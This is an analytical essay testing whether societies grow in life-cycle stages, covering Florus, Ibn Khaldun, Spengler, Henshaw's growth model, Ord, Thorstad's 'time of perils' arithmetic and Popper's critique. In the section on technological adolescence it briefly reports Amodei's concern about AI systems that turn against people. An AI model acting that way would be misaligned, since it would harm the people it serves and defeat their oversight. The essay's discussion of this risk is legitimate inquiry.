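# Can societies be said to grow in stages? Testing life-cycle models of civilisations, economies and world crises

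## What the growth analogy claims

The growth analogy is the claim that a society develops as an organism does, so we can learn about societies from how organisms grow, age and die. Writers have applied it to cities, dynasties, economies, civilisations and humanity as a whole. The Roman historian Florus gave one of its plainest statements in the second century AD, in the preface to his *Epitome of Roman History*. He asked readers to think of the Roman people as one man, and divided their history into four ages. Infancy lasted nearly 250 years, under the kings, while Rome fought its neighbours. Youth lasted another 250, during which Rome conquered Italy. Manhood was the 200 years to Augustus, the first emperor, in which Rome conquered the rest of the world. Old age was the two centuries or so up to Florus's day, when idle emperors let the state lose its strength.

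At the end of the preface, Florus wrote that under the emperor Trajan Rome was raising its arms again, and its old age had found new vigour "as if youth were restored to it". This does not fit the analogy, because old men do not regain their youth. Either Florus had misjudged Rome's age or a state can be rejuvenated in a way that a body cannot, and he offered no way of telling which. Writers who used the four ages also did not all date them alike. The early Christian writer Lactantius credited the scheme to Seneca, and the old biographical entry *Florus, Lucius Annæus* notes that Seneca and Florus drew the boundaries between the ages in different places.

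### Three versions of the analogy

Not everyone who uses the analogy borrows the same part of an organism's life. Life-cycle models apply the whole course of that life to societies, from birth through growth, maturity and decline to death.

In a milder version of the analogy, a society grows, goes through a difficult youth, and settles into a maturity with no set end. Anyone who calls a present crisis "growing pains" relies on this version, because the phrase reassures people by implying that maturity will follow.

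A stage model can also claim only that societies pass through named phases in a fixed order, without comparing them to organisms. Facts about animals would not count for or against such a model. Marxism is the best-known example. *"Crisis" in Contemporary History and Historiography* (Graf and Jarausch, 2017) describes crises in Marxism as phases of turmoil in which hostile powers struggle until a new stage of history arrives.

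### From the ages of Rome to Spengler

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun set out a full life-cycle model in *The Muqaddimah* (1377). He held that a dynasty does not usually outlast three generations of forty years each, or 120 years in all. In his account, a people gains power through "group feeling" (*asabiyya* in Arabic), the solidarity that makes them defend one another and press their claims together. It is strongest among desert tribes who share hardship. The generation that conquers still has it. Their children grow up in comfort under a ruler who keeps the glory for himself, and they get used to obeying, though they remember how their parents lived. The grandchildren have forgotten the desert and cannot defend themselves, so the ruler has to bring in outsiders to support him.

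Ibn Khaldun also described five phases of rule. In the first, the founders seize power and share it. In the second, a ruler shuts out his own kin. The third is a time of leisure and great buildings. In the fourth, rulers are content to copy their predecessors, and in the fifth, they squander what they inherited.

Ibn Khaldun's account of luxury and lost solidarity gives a social cause that doesn't depend on how bodies age. His figure of 120 years is tied more closely to the body, because he also gives it as the natural span of a human life. He cites the forty years that the Israelites spent in the desert to support his forty-year generation.

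He also qualified the rule. Dynasties may last a few years more or less, and they may last longer when "by chance, no one appears to attack them". A worn-out dynasty can therefore survive well past 120 years without refuting his theory, if nobody attacks it. But an old dynasty that beat off a serious attacker would refute it, because he held that a challenger at that point meets no one capable of repelling him.

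The English philosopher Herbert Spencer compared societies to organisms without giving them a fixed lifespan. *The Social Organism* (1860) lists four similarities: societies start small and grow, some of them ten-thousandfold; their structure becomes more complex; their parts come to depend on one another; and the whole outlives its members. It also lists four differences: a society has no definite outward shape, its members do not form a continuous mass, they can move about, and all of them can feel, whereas in an animal only a special tissue does. Spencer argued that most of these differences were minor (plants often have vague shapes, and a farmer works the same spot all his life), but he accepted the last one. Because a society has no consciousness of its own, he wrote, its members' lives should not be merged in the life of the whole.

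Neither list includes ageing or a natural lifespan. Spencer's body politic continues from generation to generation, growing in size and organisation. He also complained that Plato and Thomas Hobbes had compared society with the human body, when the evidence supported at most a comparison with living bodies in general. The complaint also applies to Florus, whose stages of infancy, youth, manhood and old age are those of a human life.

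The German writer Oswald Spengler brought death back into the growth analogy. In the introduction to *The Decline of the West* (1918), he asked whether cultures run through stages in an "ordered and obligatory sequence", and whether birth, youth, age and death might have a rigorous meaning for them that nobody had yet worked out. The British historian Arnold Toynbee read the book in the 1920s and wondered whether his own vast comparative project was still worth doing, as Sandall recounts in *The Decline of the West, and unacknowledged debts*.

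The analogy changed as biology did. In *Do Metaphors Evolve* (2013), Mouton follows the social organism from Plato to modern sociology and finds that each age drew the comparison from the science of its time. After William Harvey described the circulation of the blood, the political theorist James Harrington compared parliament to a heart with two ventricles. Spencer compared telegraph wires to nerves. By the 1980s sociologists were publishing on the "birth frequencies" and "death rates" of organisations, and one later study covered the credit unions of New York City from 1914 to 1990. Rousseau had written a chapter on the death of the body politic, but he never wrote of a death rate. Mouton takes the explanation from the sociologist Robert Nisbet, a leading critic of the growth analogy, who argued that Darwinian biology became a statistical science of populations, while nineteenth-century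 theories of social evolution dealt in types. The change was a real advance for anyone who wants to test the analogy, because a death rate requires many cases, counted in the same way, including those that do not suit the theory.

### Crisis as a medical word

The word "crisis", which ties present troubles to this tradition, came from medicine. Davies (2024) explains in *From Regions to the World* that in Greek medicine it meant the climax of a fever, after which the patient either died or recovered. Later writers applied the word to society. Langstaff, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, quotes the philosopher Giorgio Agamben on a narrower sense, the doctor's judgement, at the decisive moment, of whether the patient would live.

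Calling a situation a crisis therefore means both diagnosing it and forecasting what may follow. Graf and Jarausch observe that a crisis, in the strict sense, is a moment of decision between two opposite futures. Davies allows for three outcomes: full recovery, recovery with permanent changes, or the death of the society.

A fever can strike at any age, though, and surviving one does not make the patient an adult. The idea of crisis as a step in growing up is closer to a later, psychological use of the word. The developmental psychologist Erik Erikson used "identity crisis" for a stage of adolescence in which a young person struggles to adjust to the demands of adult life. In the medical sense, calling the world's troubles a crisis means only that the outcome is undecided and will soon be settled. Anyone who calls them adolescent is also making a claim about the world's stage of development,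 which needs separate evidence.

### What an argument from analogy can do

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which different sets of elements share the same system of relations, whether or not the elements are alike. Such a likeness can lead people to carry conclusions from one set to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of the resulting argument. A source and a target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one, despite their known differences.

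In the growth analogy, the organism is the source and the society is the target. Spencer's two lists give the known likenesses and differences. The inferred feature is whatever the writer wants to carry over from the organism to the society, such as old age, a lifespan or an adulthood still to come.

An argument from analogy can turn out right or wrong, and its form may not show which. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds for their effect on spasms when he noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. The curled tails gave him a reason to test this, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that he was right. Nineteenth-century physicists used an analogy too when they treated atoms as tuning forks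 and searched spectral lines for the patterns of a vibrating instrument. The analogy guided their work for years, but quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

Counting similarities does not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy, and it gives an absurd example to show why. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "has the same length as", said of line segments, have the same logical properties. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but the logical similarity gives no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

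The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition, that the inferred feature must be causally connected to the shared ones in the source. The encyclopedia considers this too strict as a general requirement, since Benjamin Franklin had only a list of resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity when he rightly guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning. The condition is still a useful test of the growth analogy. Societies and organisms both grow larger, more complex and more interdependent. If those three changes cause bodies to age, there is some reason to expect societies to age. If bodies age because of what happens in cells and genes, Spencer's likenesses could all be genuine and still give no reason to expect it. Ibn Khaldun comes closer to meeting the condition than Florus, because he named a cause of decline that operates in societies.

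An analogy may also shape the evidence meant to test it. A historian who already believes in four ages will find four, and can move the boundaries between them until they fit.

### Six claims that can be tested

The full analogy contains six claims. Since the analogy provides only a reason to investigate, each claim has to be tested separately, and each has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

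1. A society is a bounded unit, with a beginning and an end that observers can date. It would count against this if historians working from the same records could not agree when a polity (any politically organised society, such as a chiefdom, state or empire) began or ended, or if government, trade and language in one region broke off centuries apart. Rome is already a hard case. Where Florus saw one man getting older, Davies sees a crisis that turned the Republic into something else. Davies also holds that the world has become a single civilisation over the past two and a half centuries. If so, there is only one specimen, and nothing to compare it with, a difficulty that the philosopher Karl Popper pressed against all supposed laws of this kind.

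2. The stages come in a fixed order. Societies that skipped stages, or ran through them backwards, about as often as chance would produce would contradict this. The test is fair only if the investigator defines each stage before looking at the dates. By Florus's own definitions, Trajan's revival was a step backwards.

3. The risk of ending depends on age. The measure is the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in the next interval, given that it has lasted until now. In adult humans it climbs steeply. If a state that had stood for 300 years were no likelier to fall in the coming decade than one that had stood for 50, the hazard rate would be flat and the claim false. A hazard rate that fell with age would contradict ageing even more directly.

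4. There is a typical lifespan. An average is not enough to show this, because any set of lifespans has one. Suppose that dynasties had a flat hazard rate and lasted 120 years on average. Half would be gone by about year 83, and roughly one in seven would still be standing after 240. Ibn Khaldun's average would then be right and his theory wrong. The claim requires lifespans to bunch around some value, and a wide scatter with many short lives and a few very long ones would count against it.

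5. The turning point, the moment at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, can be seen in advance. Anyone can find it afterwards. Forecasts with dates attached, made beforehand, that did no better than a simple guess would count against the claim. So would estimates of the turning point that kept moving as new data came in.

6. Decline comes mainly from within. The contrary observation is a society in good order that fell to a blow from outside. Davies gives the societies of the Americas after 1492 as the classic case, and sets against it the European famine of 1315 to 1317, when bad but not extraordinary weather struck a population that had already run out of slack. He concedes that the two kinds of cause are often hard to separate, because a sudden event frequently brings a slow process to its climax. The cleanest test would compare societies that took the same blow and ask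 whether the ones already in difficulty suffered more.

The three versions of the analogy depend on these to different degrees. A life-cycle model like Ibn Khaldun's or Spengler's requires nearly all of them, though it could do without a foreseeable turning point. Growth to a lasting maturity requires a bounded unit and an order of stages, and also the turning point if the model is used to judge where the world now stands. A bare stage model requires little more than an order of stages and something that passes through them. A flat hazard rate would therefore seriously undermine Ibn Khaldun's model but would not affect Spencer's.

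## Present world crises read as a stage of growth

*Understanding Nature's Purpose in Starting All New Lives with Compound Growth* is a detailed modern statement of the milder growth analogy, in which a difficult youth leads to a lasting maturity. Jessie Henshaw, a systems scientist with a background in physics and architecture, argues there that all "new lives" develop in the same way. The term covers anything that builds itself up from a small beginning by compound growth, including plants, animals, storms, businesses, friendships, economies and civilisations. If they do all develop in the same way, we can learn what the world economy should do next from how plants and businesses develop.

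Henshaw got the idea in the 1970s while using smoke to trace air currents in houses. Columns of warm air rose from a heated surface, sped up as they grew, and broke away from the surface that fed them. Henshaw concluded that growth always changes the conditions around it until it interrupts itself and turns into something else.

### Egg, nest and world

In Henshaw's model, a new life passes through three environments, and a particular event marks its entry into each. The "germ" starts growth in the egg, a protected place such as a womb or a founder's garage, where the new life multiplies its first pattern and uses up its starting supplies. The "turn-forward" takes it into the nest, which is still sheltered, where it stops multiplying and adapts to what lies ahead. "Release" sends it into the world to live among others. The turn-forward is birth for an animal and, for an architect, the point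 when the concept is complete but the detailed work has not begun.

Compound growth gets a new life to a useful size quickly. At a constant rate of one cell a second, a fetus would need about 32,000 years to reach the trillion cells that Henshaw gives for a newborn (Henshaw's figure of 900 years is too low). But the starting pattern cannot prepare the new life for everything it will meet, so at some point the new life has to stop copying that pattern and start learning.

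Henshaw draws the change as two curves joined in the middle. In the egg, each step of growth is proportional to the distance already covered. In the nest, each step is proportional to the distance still to go. If *x* is the size of the system, *B*₁ its starting level and *B*₂ its final level, then

- egg: d*x*/d*t* = *a*(*x* − *B*₁)
- nest: d*x*/d*t* = *b*(*B*₂ − *x*)

The result is an S-shaped curve, and the turn-forward is its turning point. The two rates must match there for the join to be smooth. The turn comes halfway up if *a* and *b* are equal, and a third of the way up if *b* is half of *a*. Nobody can measure *b* before the nest stage begins, so nobody can tell from growth in the egg when the turn is due.

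### The case that the world's turn is overdue

Henshaw argues that the world economy should already have turned. Since about 1970, world GDP, energy use, carbon emissions and food production have each grown at a nearly constant rate, and in constant proportion to one another. Henshaw takes this as evidence that the economy behaves as one system driven by one feedback. The economy has doubled its conversion of natural resources into wealth about every 22 years. Its rapid growth began around 1780 with James Watt's rotary steam engine.

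The feedback comes from investors, who reinvest their profits to earn more. Henshaw compares them to the villagers in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", who put more and more cows on a failing pasture to get the same amount of milk. In Henshaw's view, both mistake growing income for growing wealth. Growth in the world economy probably began to destroy wealth some sixty years ago, when the environmental crisis first became big news.

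A diagram in the paper shows the effect of delay by comparing five possible times for a growing system to start turning. The two earliest turns go smoothly, and the next two cause increasing disruption. In the fifth case, the system collapses before it can respond. Systems that turn early and late end up at about the same level at about the same time, so turning early loses little. Henshaw describes the scenario as fictional, and it illustrates the claim about delay without giving evidence for it.

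On this reading, present crises are symptoms of a late move from growth to maturity. *Why natural growth is our natural and likely only way out* (Henshaw, 2021) puts the first stage of modern civilisation at around 300 years, and attributes its "existential crisis" to not knowing how to move on to maturity. In *A guide to nature’s growth crisis Thrutopia!* (2022), Henshaw argues that every growing system meets such a crisis, and that a good response makes it milder. Besides environmental damage, Henshaw expects congestion, miscommunication and failures of cooperation, because compound growth makes people reorganise their lives faster and faster. Henshaw thinks these social problems could arrive before the material limits.

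Henshaw's proposed remedy is for investors to spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, as the owners of a successful family business often do. Suppose they earn 5% a year on their capital. If they reinvest all of the profit, the capital doubles in about 14 years, and if they reinvest half, in about 28. If they spend it all, the capital stays the same size and keeps yielding the same profit. Henshaw would direct the money to needs such as climate relief, and credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with an early form of the idea. The proposal doesn't depend on the comparison with eggs and nests, and might be good policy even if the model were wrong. It might also fail to stop growth, since new inventions can raise output without new capital.

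### What would contradict the model

Steady growth shows that the world economy has not turned. Henshaw cites the crises as evidence that it is late in turning, then uses that lateness to explain the crises. To avoid this circularity, he would need a measure of lateness that did not depend on how much trouble a system was in. Researchers could record, for a thousand young companies, how much of its market each had captured when it stopped reinvesting most of its profits, and see whether the late ones failed more often. They could not make the same comparison for the world economy, because there is only one.

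The model also fits nearly any history. Henshaw says a system may exhaust its first resource, grow too fast and become unstable, or mature and last. Along the way it may take detours, slide back, recover or stall. *I asked 'Grok' what'd cause us to grow up?*, an undated post on Henshaw's blog, reduces the choice to growing up or dying, and another post there adds a later stage of decline. Almost the only thing the model rules out is endless compound growth, which we already know is impossible on a finite planet.

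Only one claim could be proved wrong, that all new lives begin with compound growth and then turn. In a footnote, Henshaw concedes that new cells born by cell division do not seem to fit. This is a large exception, since much of life on Earth consists of single cells that reproduce by dividing. Henshaw is right to mention it, but the paper gives no rule for telling what else might be an exception. Without one, we cannot tell whether the world economy has to follow the pattern.

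Henshaw also tries to derive the S-curve from the conservation of energy. The argument is that because energy cannot be created or destroyed, no process can transfer it at an infinite rate, so a system cannot jump from one state to another. The change has to speed up gradually and then slow down gradually, and the simplest curve that describes this is an S.

The first step needs the extra premise that no real process has infinite power, because conservation fixes the total amount of energy but doesn't limit how fast it moves. That premise is easy to grant. If a system then starts at rest and comes to rest at a higher level without a jump, its rate of growth must rise from zero and later fall back to zero, so its curve must bend somewhere. The conclusion is harder to accept for the world economy, because whether it will come to rest at a higher level is the question at issue. A smooth curve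 can also level off and climb again, swing up and down, or rise and sink back to nothing. Two of the three outcomes that Henshaw describes are failures, and energy is also conserved when a business fails.

Henshaw offers two methods for checking the model against particular cases. The first is to look for continuity in time series, such as a town's growth records or the hours spent on an office project. A technique called derivative reconstruction recovers a smooth process from irregular data, and the slopes of the recovered curve show where growth turned. The second method trains the observer, who chooses a process, sketches its curve, labels the germ, the turn-forward and the other milestones, puts the sketch away for some hours or days, and then redraws it. The observer tries to learn something new with each look, to avoid simply confirming earlier ideas.

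These methods may well help people notice things, but it's hard to see how either could give a negative result. The observer begins with a list of milestones and looks for each one. If data depart from the trend, Henshaw advises treating the departure as a possible sign of another system at work. That will sometimes be right, but it means a poor fit never has to count against the curve. A stricter test would give several trained observers the same unlabelled records, with some random series mixed in. If the methods work, the observers should agree on where the turns are and find none in the random series.

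Henshaw's best reply is that the model is a diagnostic guide, not a law of forecasting. The paper calls its diagram of the stages "a map of what to look for" and says that nature is not predetermined, and *Why natural growth is our natural and likely only way out* describes the same diagram as "something of a list". A doctor's checklist also forbids nothing, and we judge it by whether doctors who use it do better than those who do not. We could judge Henshaw's model the same way, by following people who use it to run a business or a project. This is a fair defence of the model as a way of asking questions. It does not cover the diagnosis of the world economy, because a checklist is only informative if healthy patients can pass it. It also does not fit well with Henshaw's description of the model as "universal".

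### Technological adolescence

Other writers place humanity a little later in life, in adolescence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. The essay begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

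Amodei describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and doubts that our social and political systems have the maturity to handle it. He ends by imagining the same story on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, gets through industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then faces its hardest test when it builds machines that think. He considers the test inevitable but leaves its result open, though he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

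Most of the essay's argument does not depend on the metaphor. Amodei discusses five kinds of danger, including AI systems that turn against people and terrorists or dictators who misuse them, and he argues mainly from how such systems behave and how fast they are improving. The word "adolescence" adds the suggestion that adulthood will follow. We expect teenagers to grow up because most earlier ones did, because their bodies mature without effort, and because adults look after them in the meantime. Nobody has observed the thousands of worlds that would provide earlier cases for humanity, which also has no known programme of development and no adults to look after it. Amodei also takes heart from humanity's habit of finding the strength and wisdom to prevail at the last minute, but any species that survived to discuss its past would have a similar record.

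The philosopher Toby Ord relies on the analogy more heavily in *The Precipice* (2020), as David Thorstad explains in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity might grow wiser even if the average person did not. Ord estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by 2100.

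### The time of perils

The idea that present crises are a stage of growth includes a claim about risk that can be stated without the metaphor. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that some planetary civilisations pass through safely and others do not. Philosophers use the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

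The fall matters far more than one might think. Suppose that the risk stayed at 20% in every century. The chance of surviving one century would be 0.8, of surviving two 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, of surviving three 0.512, and so on. Adding up all these chances gives the expected number of further centuries survived. If *r* is the risk per century and *q* = 1 − *r* is the chance of surviving one, the sum is

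*S* = *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …

Everything after the first term equals *q* times the whole sum, so *S* = *q* + *qS*. Therefore *S* = *q*/(1 − *q*) = (1 − *r*)/*r*. For a risk of 20%, *S* = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Humanity could then expect to last four more centuries on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of lasting ten. Removing this century's risk altogether would raise the average only to five, because the danger would return in the next century. Thorstad therefore argues that people who think the risk is very high have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it astronomically valuable, unless the time of perils will end.

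If the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level *s*, the expected number of further centuries becomes

(1 − *q*ᴺ)(1 − *r*)/*r* + *q*ᴺ(1 − *s*)/*s*

With *r* at 20%, this gives:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Expected further centuries if risk then falls to 1% | If it falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 641 |
| 5 | 35 | 330 |
| 10 | 14 | 111 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 |

The risk has to fall a long way, and soon. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to put everything into surviving. The second is almost certain to die, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time left.

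This future does not look much like adulthood either. The hazard rate for adult humans climbs with age, but the time of perils hypothesis requires humanity's to drop and then stay low for thousands of years.

### Whether humanity will mature in time

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so they need a reason to expect that humanity will learn to control it. Thorstad examines three such reasons.

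The first is wisdom, and here his criticism applies directly to the idea that humanity will grow up. He finds the argument "thin on details", because neither Sagan nor Ord says much about why wisdom should increase or how it would reduce the risk so quickly. He then considers two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to it. Patience is limited too, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

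Thorstad's limit of twenty is less damaging than it sounds. If twenty times the concern reduced the risk to a twentieth, it would fall from 20% to 1%. If that happened after two more dangerous centuries, humanity could expect to last about 65 centuries in total instead of four. That would be a long future, though it would not make reducing the risk astronomically valuable, which is the claim Thorstad is attacking. Unity could also reduce the danger directly, because rivalry between states is one of its causes, most obviously in the case of nuclear war, and a united humanity would have less rivalry. Thorstad's request for a mechanism is harder to answer. It resembles Hesse's condition for a good analogy, since a likeness to a growing child gives little reason to expect maturity unless something in societies brings it about, as development does in children.

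In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth, people divide their work between producing goods and producing safety. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they put more effort into safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, which under some conditions gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts its assumptions. Consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids could steer them towards the Earth. The result also assumes that societies divide their effort optimally, but each country would rather leave the work of global safety to others, and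 Aschenbrenner accepts that the division may not be optimal.

The third reason is space settlement. A disaster on one planet need not destroy people on another, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settlements light years apart would have years to prepare. Thorstad replies that spreading that far would take many millennia. Closer settlements would protect mainly against natural disasters, and Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only one in ten thousand.

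Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, limited his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. He leaves open the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage such risks. Amodei has a related hope that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent later dangers, though he says this is not guaranteed.

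People don't have to be confident in the hypothesis to act on it. Suppose someone sees a one-in-ten chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after two centuries, and a nine-in-ten chance that it will stay at 20%. They should expect humanity to survive about 68 more centuries on average, with nearly all of that average coming from the less likely case. This may be a good reason to try to bring about the fall in risk, but it doesn't justify describing the present danger as a stage that humanity is passing through, since the same person thinks the danger will probably never end.

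### The economy as a tumour

Henshaw quotes the economist Kate Raworth as saying that something trying to grow forever inside a healthy living system threatens the health of the whole. Henshaw sees this as a reason for the economy to mature. The economist Wim Naudé is much less hopeful. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) compares industrial growth to cancer and concludes that the Industrial Revolution began the last phase of human existence.

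He starts from the Hard Steps model, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's history. If an event requires *k* unlikely steps, the chance that it has happened by time *t* rises roughly in proportion to *t*ᵏ. Cancer follows a similar rule, because a cell must accumulate several mutations before it becomes malignant. With an exponent of 6, a person of 60 has 729 times the risk of a person of 20, because tripling the age multiplies the risk by 3⁶.

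Naudé counts at least six steps to the Industrial Revolution: a large population, useful knowledge, a move to smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. He dates the last step to about 1700. He compares the economic growth that followed to a cancer. Once a cell has all its mutations, it multiplies until the tumour kills the patient, typically at a total weight of about a kilogram. He argues that the world economy has doubled about every 38 years since 1750 and will similarly keep growing until it overwhelms the Earth.

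His own data do not support the six steps. When he fitted a power law to estimates of world GDP from the year 1 to 1700, the exponent, which was meant to give the number of steps, came out at 0.6. He kept the six steps and recalculated GDP to fit them, which lowered the figure for 1600 from $778 billion to $681 billion. He points out that the original figures are partly guesswork, but that is a reason to draw no conclusion from them. Even the new series would not give 6 in the original regression, because its slope never exceeds about 4.3. The power law also describes how often an event has happened by a given age among many patients or many planets, whereas world GDP measures the size of one economy, so the slope of GDP cannot give the number of steps.

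Nor does the cancer comparison tell Naudé when the end will come. He gets his main dates from other arguments:

- The Doomsday Argument assumes that we are typical humans, so there is an even chance that at least half of all human births have already happened. There have been about 117 billion. At 134 million births a year, the next 117 billion would take 873 years, or about 3,500 if birth rates fall as some demographers project.
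- Similar reasoning about the 326 years since 1700 gives industrial civilisation a 95% chance of lasting between 8 and 12,714 more years.
- If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, its waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water in about 414 years. An artificial superintelligence that raised economic growth to 35% a year would shorten this to 26 years by his calculation, or 30 if he had divided by the rate of energy growth in his own equation.

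The first two arguments would apply equally to healthy growth, and an interval of 8 to nearly 13,000 years is too wide to check soon. The waste-heat calculation is more solid, but it shows only that energy use cannot keep growing at that rate for four more centuries. An economy could survive within that limit by levelling off, and Henshaw could cite the same calculation as a reason to do so.

These writers largely agree that growth took off about three centuries ago and has given people the power to destroy themselves. They differ on what kind of living thing has been growing.

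| Comparison | Where the world stands now | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| New life leaving the egg (Henshaw) | At birth, and late | Maturity, or collapse if the turn fails |
| Young child (Ord) | In infancy | Adulthood, if humanity acquires the virtues |
| Adolescent (Amodei) | Entering a rite of passage | Adulthood or destruction |
| Tumour (Naudé) | Multiplying inside its host | Death of the host |

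Naudé calculates that if humanity's whole existence were a life of 100 years, it would now be 99 years and 8 months old. Other authors describe it as an infant or a teenager, so humanity's stage of life depends on the author.

The growth record cannot show whether the economy is more like an embryo or a tumour, because both multiply exponentially at first. They differ later because a tumour has lost the controls that slow an embryo's growth. Naudé and Henshaw both make claims about whether an economy has such controls, which economists could examine without the biological analogy. Naudé argues that interest-bearing debt forces the economy to keep growing, because the banks would otherwise collapse. Henshaw argues that investors could spend their profits and still go on earning them.

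## Arguments that societies cannot have life cycles

Some critics think the growth analogy fails regardless of the historical evidence. They argue that history supplies only one case, that a civilisation is not something that can be born or die, or that people's choices rule out a fixed course of life. If any of these arguments held without qualification, there would be little point in testing the analogy against the historical record.

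### One caterpillar

Karl Popper made the best-known of these arguments in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his word for the belief that social science should aim to predict history by finding the laws or rhythms behind it. In section 27 he argues from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Scientists have to test a law on new cases before they can take it seriously.
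2. The development of human society is a single process, and it has happened only once.
3. Therefore nobody can test a law of its development, or foresee from its past what it will do next.

In a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces, Popper compared this to watching one caterpillar. However carefully we watched it, we would have no reason to expect it to become a butterfly unless people had already seen other caterpillars do so.

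Popper allowed that a single case might suggest a law that happened to be true. The sociologist Eric Dunning, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, points out that Popper was therefore justified in claiming only that we cannot know whether such a law exists, although he wrote as if there were none. Dunning's correction is fair, but it doesn't help forecasters, who cannot use a law they cannot know.

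The argument is strongest against writers who treat the whole world as one growing thing, because they have no other worlds to compare it with. Henshaw offers plants, storms and businesses as comparisons, but these are relevant only if the world economy belongs in the same class, and observing the world economy cannot show whether it does.

The caterpillar argument is weaker against Ibn Khaldun's theory, because there have been many dynasties. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, objected that Popper had grouped two very different kinds of theory under one name. Theories such as Oswald Spengler's and Toynbee's describe a recurring pattern, while those such as Marx's describe a history that moves on without repeating itself. The caterpillar argument is about history as a single process, so it does not apply to a theory about a pattern that many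 societies repeat.

Popper answered theories of repetition separately. He accepted that history sometimes repeats itself in certain respects, citing the tyrannies of ancient Greece and of modern times. But he argued that the circumstances differ so much that we have no good reason to expect the later case to keep following the earlier one. He added that people who already believe in life cycles will find them nearly everywhere, because they choose their facts in the light of the theory.

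### Finding more caterpillars

Dunning is a follower of Norbert Elias, a sociologist who studied how societies change over centuries. Dunning replies that whether two things count as the same depends partly on how generally we describe them. No two crystals or stars are identical, yet astronomers have found patterns in the histories of stars and tested them on new observations. He also thinks Popper made the search for repetition look hopeless by comparing societies more than two thousand years apart. He thinks it would be fairer to compare the Greek tyrannies with one another, or Hitler's Germany with Mussolini's Italy, Franco's Spain, Salazar's Portugal, Stalin's Russia and Chile after Allende.

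The reply is right in principle but hard to apply, as the list of modern tyrannies shows. Hitler and Mussolini helped Franco win the Spanish Civil War, and dictators learned from each other. Cases that influence one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *e* of all dynasties last longer than 120 years. If someone studies *n* dynasties, chosen fairly and independent of one another, the chance that none of them lasts that long is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share of exceptions that the study could easily have missed:

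*e* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05

| Independent dynasties studied, all short-lived | Share of exceptions still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

As Popper said, we can learn almost nothing from a single case. We can learn a good deal from twenty dynasties, but if they fell in four waves of invasion, they may provide little more evidence than four independent cases.

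The philosopher Nikolai Rozov (1997) defends theoretical history while accepting much of Popper's case. He agrees that nobody can test a law of world history as a whole, so he recommends "middle-range" laws, which hold for one type of society within stated limits. Physicists similarly describe how light travels through a crystal, a liquid and a gas. Popper had also complained that any universal laws in history would be trivial. His example was the law that a larger army beats a smaller one if all else is equal, which he used to explain the partition of Poland in 1772. Rozov answers that it is far from trivial to ask when powerful states partition a weak neighbour and when they protect it. Likewise, a life-cycle theory becomes interesting when it can be used to predict which states are likely to end soon, since everyone already knows that states end.

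Life cycles are also hard to measure, because few records of past societies contain usable numbers. Rozov replies that historians often need only a ranking. They may know which of two armies was stronger without being able to put a figure on the strength of either. Similarly, to test the claim that a society's outward power peaks after its inner vitality has begun to fail, a historian needs only to rank periods by power and by vitality. But rankings depend on judgement, and a historian who knows when an empire fell may well rank its vitality low in the century before. The people who do the ranking should therefore not know which theory is being tested.

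Rozov and Popper agree on how to choose cases. Rozov faults Oswald Spengler and Toynbee for picking examples that confirmed their theories, and says researchers should search for counterexamples instead. In practice, a researcher has to choose societies by a fixed rule before looking at how they ended.

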